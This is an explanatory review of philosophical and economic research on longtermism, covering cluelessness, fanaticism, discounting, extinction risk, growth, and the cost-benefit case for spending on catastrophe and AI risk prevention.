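Mogensen thinks that judging the value of donating bed nets is easy only if we ignore the long run. Some studies find that when fewer children die, parents have correspondingly fewer children, while others find that births fall by less, so the population grows. A larger population might damage the environment or speed up innovation, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. On Bostrom's estimates of the number of future lives, a change in that risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would matter more than the lives of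 all the children the nets save.

Mogensen then adds the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability assignment in the range. Because the evidence is so mixed, he thinks at least one reasonable assignment will favour Make-A-Wish. A donor who cares only about doing the most good may therefore give to either charity. He admits that he can't prove the range is this wide and relies on intuition for that step.

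The maximality rule has odd results. Suppose you have no precise view about whether it will rain, and someone offers you two bets in turn. One pays $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but the rule allows you to refuse both. Mogensen thinks the alternative rules are no better overall. One judges every option by its worst expected value, which he considers far too pessimistic.

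Another alternative permits an option only if it comes out best on at least one probability assignment. This might rule out Make-A-Wish if a donor can choose from many charities. On assignments where nets look bad because they increase the population, family planning would look better than Make-A-Wish, and where nets look bad for other reasons, other targeted projects may look better. But ruling out Make-A-Wish would not show that nets are the best choice, and Mogensen also doubts that we have good enough evidence about the side effects of family planning.

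One could also reject imprecise credences. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, describes our probabilities in these cases as fragile, meaning more evidence or thought could easily change them. A donor could then act on her best guess, though she would have a strong reason to investigate first. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, denies that there must always be a best guess. He thinks we should sometimes decline to say whether one outcome is more likely than, less likely than, or exactly as likely as another.

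Finally, one might find the conclusion about Make-A-Wish so implausible that one of the premises must be wrong. Mogensen has some sympathy with this and is inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them, takes the long run seriously and doesn't understate our uncertainty. The intuition is weaker evidence than it looks, because it probably comes from the near-term benefits of nets, which nobody in this debate disputes.

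Mogensen doubts that funding work aimed directly at the far future would help longtermists get around their uncertainty about long-run effects, because nobody can observe whether such projects achieve their ultimate aims.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far the problem has been how to assign probabilities to possibilities we can describe. There may also be many possibilities that no one has thought of. Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the existential risks that worry people most today were largely unimaginable a century ago.

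Adding an entry for "something else" to the calculation doesn't help much, because we would still have to estimate its value. Suppose a programme saves 10 lives and has a 1% chance of some unforeseen outcome. If the average value of that outcome could be anything from 2,000 lives lost to 2,000 saved, it adds between −20 and +20 lives to the expected value, which could make the total negative.

People usually look hardest for the effects they hope to have, so the effects they have missed may be worse on average than those they have found. We therefore may not be able to assume, as we could with the old lady, that unforeseen benefits and harms are equally likely. In a 2025 sequence of posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, DiGiovanni argues that this kind of ignorance leaves impartial altruists unable to say which of their options is better in expectation.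 If so, even a donor with precise views about every known risk could not rank their options. One could respond by favouring research and options that are easy to reverse, but their long-run effects are uncertain too.

### Tarsney's model

Tarsney asks the narrower question of whether the far future still matters most once we allow for how hard it is to make a lasting difference. He assumes that we can assign precise probabilities, that more total welfare is always better and that we should maximise expected value.

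Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 1,000 years. After that, what he calls exogenous nullifying events can cancel the benefit. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway. Or another intelligent species might have evolved to replace humanity if it had died out, in which case saving humanity made less difference than it seemed.

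The expected value of the research is

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where p is the increase in the chance of surviving the first 1,000 years, v(t) is the value of having a civilisation at a later time t, and r is the yearly rate of nullifying events. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by then.

Tarsney deliberately makes most of his assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for 1,000 years, its chance of surviving would rise by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p, the resulting increase in the chance of survival, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Other published estimates imply much higher values of p, up to 10⁻⁷.

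In the steady state model, humanity never leaves the solar system and v(t) stays at roughly today's level. In the cubic growth model, people start settling other stars in 1,000 years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The table gives the value of the pandemic research as a multiple of the value of the public health programmes.

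| Average time between nullifying events | Steady state | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With cubic growth, the research is better if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks this is plausible but far from obvious. In the steady state model, r has to be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years, and a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth more often than that. But the steady state result is very sensitive to his pessimistic assumptions. If p were one in ten billion and the solar system supported 100 times as much value as Earth does now, the research would be better even with one event every 170 years or so.

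Tarsney thinks we shouldn't pick a single value for r or a single model, because we don't know which is right. Suppose you are almost certain that humanity will stay on Earth, but allow a one-in-a-billion chance that it will settle the stars and face only one nullifying event every 100 million years. That possibility alone makes the research about 450 times better than the health programmes. The chance that this future comes about and that your $1 million makes the difference is about 2 × 10⁻²³.

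The case for longtermism therefore looks strong if we simply maximise expected value, but on some reasonable views about the world, it depends on these minuscule probabilities. Tarsney also doesn't answer Mogensen, because he assumes that the research makes survival more likely. If we can't tell whether p is positive or negative, a larger future just increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm.

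### Fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good that is certain. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), a GPI working paper, that both fanaticism and its alternatives are hard to accept.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" describes a case in which you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. This looks like an excellent trade, so you accept, and he offers the same terms again. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly die tonight.

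Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for comparing risky prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, you should make every trade. On a timid theory, you should at some point turn down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. On a non-transitive theory, each trade is an improvement but the last ticket is not better than the first, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

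Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. His *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that people who reject it may have to let their choices depend on things they can't affect. For example, one way to reject fanaticism is to say that extra good lives matter less when there have already been many. A donor who holds this view might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

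Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we should treat small enough probabilities as zero. Otherwise, he says, people will needlessly end up poor or close to death in cases like the devil's offer. If the cutoff were one in a billion, Tarsney's donor could ignore the pandemic research on his pessimistic estimate of p, but not on the estimate of one in ten million.

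It is hard to say which probabilities should fall below the cutoff. The chance that any one donor's gift prevents extinction might fall below it, even if all the gifts together would noticeably reduce the risk. If everyone ignored their own contribution for this reason, nobody would give. Greaves and MacAskill make a related point about society as a whole, which has a much larger chance of making a difference. They also note that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt against a one-in-a-million risk of death. This is a good defence of public spending on large risks, but it gives less support to projects that are worthwhile only because of a remote chance of settling the galaxy.

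### How many decisions does longtermism cover?

In *The scope of longtermism*, written at GPI, Thorstad (2021) argues that longtermism might be wrong about most decisions even if it is right about a few projects. He gives three reasons why an option's expected long-term benefits will rarely exceed the short-term effects at stake.

Most effects don't last. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and economists found no significant differences in poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed parts of Vietnam decades after the war. Some effects seem to persist, such as the loss of social trust in African regions hit hardest by the slave trade, but findings of persistence are few and many are controversial.

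Possible long-term benefits and harms also tend to offset each other. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, and it is still hard to say whether for better or worse. Thorstad thinks that when we have so little evidence, we should treat good and bad long-term effects as roughly equally likely.

People can also choose only from options they know about. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness on particular days might transform the world's future, but a donor who doesn't know which children these are has to choose among ordinary charities. When those charities prevent blindness, the value probably comes mostly from the effects on the children's own lives.

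Thorstad allows that NASA's asteroid survey may have been an exception, because scientists understand asteroids well and extinction is permanent. He estimates that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life, assuming that there will be 10¹³ such lives and that early warning would always prevent extinction. He seems to leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance that a large asteroid will hit Earth in a given century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, so even this favourable case beats bednets only if there will be more than 10¹³ future lives.

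Thorstad is more doubtful about AI and engineered pandemics, where there is less evidence and attempts to help can backfire. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry safer. He suggests they may have helped fund a company that will build dangerous systems.

One reply, drawn from Greaves and MacAskill's work, is that a single sufficiently good option is enough, no matter how many others have effects that fade or cancel out. Anyone free to spend money on any cause can choose that option, and their 2021 thesis covers only the most important decisions. This reply is strong for philanthropists and governments setting their overall priorities. It doesn't extend longtermism to the decisions of a health official with a fixed budget for treating blindness, and it still requires at least one project whose long-term benefits we can trust.

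If Thorstad is right, people who give to bednets can rely on the near-term benefits. Mogensen would object that a little uncertainty about the long run is enough to outweigh those benefits. They disagree partly about how large the long-term effects are in expectation. In the example of the programme that saves 10 lives, suppose the later stakes were 100 lives instead of 1,000. The same range of probabilities would then give an expected value between +8 and +12 lives, and we could recommend the programme without knowing how the future will go.

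## How should discounting, extinction risk and growth be weighed?

The population estimates behind strong longtermism give a life in the year 3000 the same weight as a life today, while economists who evaluate public projects usually give later benefits less weight. These practices conflict less than they seem to, because there are two different reasons to discount.

### The Ramsey rule

The standard formula for the discount rate goes back to work on saving by the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

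r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate at which we should discount extra goods and services. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is how much less welfare counts for each year it is delayed. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much.

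Common estimates are 1.5 for η and 2% a year for g. Even if δ is zero, r is then 3%, and $100 of goods a century from now is worth only about $5 today. This is because people will be about seven times richer by then and an extra $100 will do much less for them, not because their welfare is treated as less important.

A positive δ discounts welfare itself. At 1% a year, welfare 500 years away has about 1/145 of the weight of welfare today, so preventing one death now would be better than preventing 144 deaths then. After 2,000 years the weight is about one 440-millionth, so almost nothing that happens in the far future could affect our choices.

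### Should welfare count for less because it comes later?

The case for setting δ at zero is that when a person is born seems no more relevant to how much her suffering matters than where she is born. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". We may still discount for the chance that future people won't exist. The economist Nicholas Stern put that chance at 0.1% a year in his 2007 review of climate change. At that rate, welfare 500 years away keeps about 60% of its weight.

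A common objection is that a zero rate is too demanding. If investments keep paying off and a great many generations follow, the present one might have to save most of its income for them. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought people could reasonably refuse and give their own generation extra weight.

Mogensen develops the best version of this idea in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?* (2022). Parents may favour their own children, so perhaps a generation may favour its nearer descendants. The philosopher Derek Parfit had objected that kinship doesn't excuse inflicting grave harm, and that our concern for distant relations should level off instead of shrinking towards nothing. Mogensen answers these objections but sees other limits to the argument, since closeness in time often doesn't match closeness of relationship. He argues that those limits largely disappear when the whole world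 community decides together.

Partiality gives particular people a reason to favour certain others. An outcome isn't worse just because its beneficiaries live later, so the argument from partiality is a stronger objection to the claim that we ought to prioritise the far future than to the claim that doing so is best. It also gives little support to discounting at a constant yearly rate. We may be closer to our grandchildren than to people in 2500, but it is hard to see why we would be much closer to people in 2500 than to people in 3000.

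The economist Antony Millner proposes an approach for planners who can't settle on a discount rate. In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020), each planner has a preferred view but accepts that she may come to hold another, and she gives some weight to how she would then judge the future. Millner shows that such planners all agree on the discount rate for the distant future, even though they still disagree about the near term. This is useful for governments but less so for longtermists, because the very far future still counts for almost nothing if the shared rate of pure time preference is above zero.

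### Giving now or later

Philip Trammell, an economist who worked at GPI, argues that a donor who is more patient than most savers can do more good by investing first and giving later. Suppose most savers have a δ of 1%. With growth and η as before, investments pay about 4% a year. Each dollar does about 3% less good each year because the people the donor wants to help are getting richer. If the donor has a δ of zero and invests her gift, the good it can do therefore grows by about 1% a year. After a century, it would do about 2.6 times as much good as if she had given it at the start.

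Trammell's *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (2021) also models donors who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the patient donors give nothing early on and the impatient ones give nothing later.

The argument assumes that the fund lasts. A government might seize the money, or later trustees might spend it on something else, and a 1% yearly chance of either would cancel the gain in this example. The argument also assumes that the cost of doing good rises no faster than the fund grows. Some gifts also earn a return, as when a healthy child grows up to earn more and support a family.

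The main reason to give now is that today's opportunities may be unusually good. Extinction is irreversible, so if the risk is much greater this century than it will be later, a patient donor should spend heavily now. The value of preventing extinction also depends greatly on whether later centuries will be safer.

### Does a high risk of extinction make prevention more valuable?

Many people who want to prevent extinction also think it is quite likely. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad argues that this pessimism weakens their case, because a dangerous future is likely to be short.

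Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth 1 and every century carries a 20% risk of extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 0.8, the chance of surviving the next one as well is 0.64, and so on. These chances add up to 4, which is the expected value of the future. Halving this century's risk raises the total to only 4.5. Even removing this century's risk raises it to only 5, because every later century would still carry a 20% risk.

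If the risk were 2% a century instead of 20%, halving it this century would still gain exactly half a century of human life, because the reduction would be ten times smaller but would protect a future worth ten times as much. That is a large gain, but no known project would halve the risk. A project that cut it by a trillionth would gain about a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might be better.

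Now suppose the risk falls to 0.1% a century after this one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9, a gain of 100, which is 200 times as much as before. The gain is smaller if the risk takes longer to fall. The same cut gains about 14 if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and about 2 if it lasts twenty.

Even the safer future, with ten billion lives per century, contains only about 10¹³ lives, a tenth of the lowest estimate that Greaves and MacAskill used. Reaching that estimate would require later risk to fall to about 0.01% a century. Thorstad also considers futures that get better over time. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, halving a constant 20% risk gains 22.5, while halving a constant 0.2% risk gains about 250,000.

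The possibility of later safety matters even if we aren't confident of it. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the EA Forum, points out that Thorstad's conclusion requires the chance of reaching near-zero risk to be extremely small. In the example above, a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.1% makes the expected gain about 10. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that even a constant risk might be much lower than people assume, since the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high.

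These replies work against anyone who dismisses later safety altogether, but they don't show that 10% is a reasonable estimate. Thorstad notes that people who fear new technology should expect even more powerful technology later. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad asks how greater wisdom would reduce the risk by so much, using political unity as an example. A world government would represent 20 times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, so preventing extinction would matter at most 20 times as much to it.

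In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised the possibility that a powerful AI system could manage all the other risks. Thorstad leaves this out, saying it involves too many difficult questions for one paper. This is a large omission, because AI is one of the few things that might reduce risk as suddenly as his model requires.

Alexandrie and Eden raise a different problem in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* Their point about disasters with no recovery also applies to saving lives. In standard population models, people whose lives we save have children, who have children in turn, so the population can stay larger indefinitely. If ten billion people are alive and births rise in proportion to the population, saving 10,000 of them makes every later generation a millionth larger. This adds as many expected future lives as cutting the risk of immediate extinction by one in a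 million.

Counting the descendants of people saved by bednets could reverse the ranking of bednets and work on AI. Saving 10,000 people at $4,000 each costs $40 million. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one in a million costs about $100 million on Greaves and MacAskill's minimum figures for AI. The comparison assumes that saving children permanently increases the population, and the evidence on that is mixed. Crowding or a shortage of land might also reduce later births. But it is inconsistent to count every descendant when estimating the value of preventing extinction and none when estimating the value of bednets.

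### Can faster growth make us safer?

Economists' more specific reason to expect greater safety later is that richer people will pay more for it. Pollution often rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to prioritise clean air, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that extinction risk could follow a similar path.

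In their model, technology determines how much a society could consume, and a planner decides how much of that to give up for safety, for example by banning dangerous products or monitoring for pandemics. Better technology raises the chance of extinction in any given year, while giving up consumption lowers it. In a poor society, extra consumption is so valuable that the planner gives up nothing, and the risk rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so the planner gives up more for safety and the risk falls.

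If η is above 1, the yearly risk eventually falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If η is 1 or less, people keep valuing extra consumption too highly for this to happen, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with an η of 1.5 and a current risk of 0.1% a year. In their example, the risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of surviving. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, the yearly risk would immediately rise to about 0.12%, so the jump would look like a mistake to the people living through it. But humanity would skip ten years of danger on the way to the safer period, and its overall chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

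Stopping growth altogether would be much worse in this model. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

Several changes to the assumptions can reverse the result:

- **The danger may come from developing technology, not from having it.** If each new invention carries a fixed risk, speed makes no difference to the total, and stopping before the dangerous inventions would be safest. If rushing makes each invention riskier, faster growth raises the total.
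- **Safety may improve on its own schedule.** Treaties or scientific understanding might take the same number of years however fast the economy grows. Faster growth then brings the dangers forward without the protection, and in one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples it reduces the chance of survival to zero.
- **Some technologies may speed up more than others.** The main result is about technology as a whole, so it doesn't support accelerating AI while leaving AI safety behind.
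- **Governments may respond badly.** The planner in the model sets safety spending at the best level, given how much she cares about the future.

Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the paper treated consumption as the source of risk, when the danger from AI and engineered pandemics comes from technology. The newer model largely answers this by having technology raise the risk directly. His other objection, about bad policy, still stands. Every country would like the others to pay for the world's safety, and some safety technologies are themselves dangerous. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also be used to send them towards it.

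In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more carefully that the growth rate that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that growing faster than that does involve a trade-off between consumption and safety. The newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) goes too far in taking the paper to mean that "risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Trammell and Aschenbrenner support regulating dangerous technologies, and one of the main ways growth helps in their model is by making people willing to accept stricter rules.

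### How much risk is worth taking for AI?

AI might raise growth far above the rates in those examples. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of automation. In the first, machines can do all the work of producing goods, including building more machines, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. Even if land and other natural resources still account for 5% of output, the long-run growth rate rises more than tenfold.

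Automating only research has less certain effects. On one standard estimate of how quickly new ideas get harder to find, it would raise long-run growth by only half, though a burst of progress could come first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if software were as efficient as the human brain, the AI chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. They don't say how likely any of this is. Wages could rise or fall, but in most of their scenarios workers' share of income falls towards zero.

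Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for such growth. He first supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year we use it. If η is 1, we should use it for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold but carry a one in three chance that everyone dies. If η is 2, we should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, we should never start, for either value of η.

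In his second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt AI. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting to adopt AI rather than continue with ordinary growth of 2%.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When η is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption isn't worth much risk, because extra goods can improve a life only up to a limit. As Jones (2025) put it in a set of slides, "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV". But if AI cured enough diseases to raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a person might reasonably accept a substantial risk of dying now in exchange.

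If AI only makes people richer, longtermists are more cautious than this, and the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate on the future does. But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%. This is because longer lives increase the number of people alive at any time, in every later generation. In a simpler example, doubling life expectancy doubles the population forever, and a total utilitarian would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

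This result depends on the choice being between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the technology is safer. For someone who cares about millions of years, a small reduction in the risk of extinction would easily make up for waiting a few decades for longer lives. But Jones also assumes that a world without AI faces no risk of extinction. If AI would protect us from other dangers, a higher risk from AI could be worth accepting.

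Jones also calculates what a careful planner would do, but companies may behave very differently. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence. If the market is large enough, the firms race even when each expects success to leave it worse off. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner add that an AI system's goals might become fixed before people realise how dangerous it is, in which case growing richer would come too late to make anyone more careful.

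### Paying for prevention now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes without appealing to the far future. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a policy with what citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of dying.

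Shulman and Thornley estimate that the United States could spend less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk that a catastrophe kills at least five billion people in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If such a catastrophe would kill six in ten Americans, the spending would save about 200,000 American lives on average. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so the benefit would be worth about $2 trillion before discounting.

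Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should argue in politics for policy based on cost-benefit analysis. A government that took strong longtermism seriously might have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reasonably refuse. Shulman and Thornley expect a cost-benefit policy to reduce existential risk almost as much as a strong longtermist one, because the most effective measures are cheap enough to be worth buying for the present generation alone.

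*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person. Jones's main example has a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the rest. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. If the total risk is 0.5%, this falls to 8.3%.

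These figures depend on guesses about how well the spending would work. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best level of spending averaged more than 8% of output. In some cases it was zero, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. None of the calculations gives any weight to future generations.
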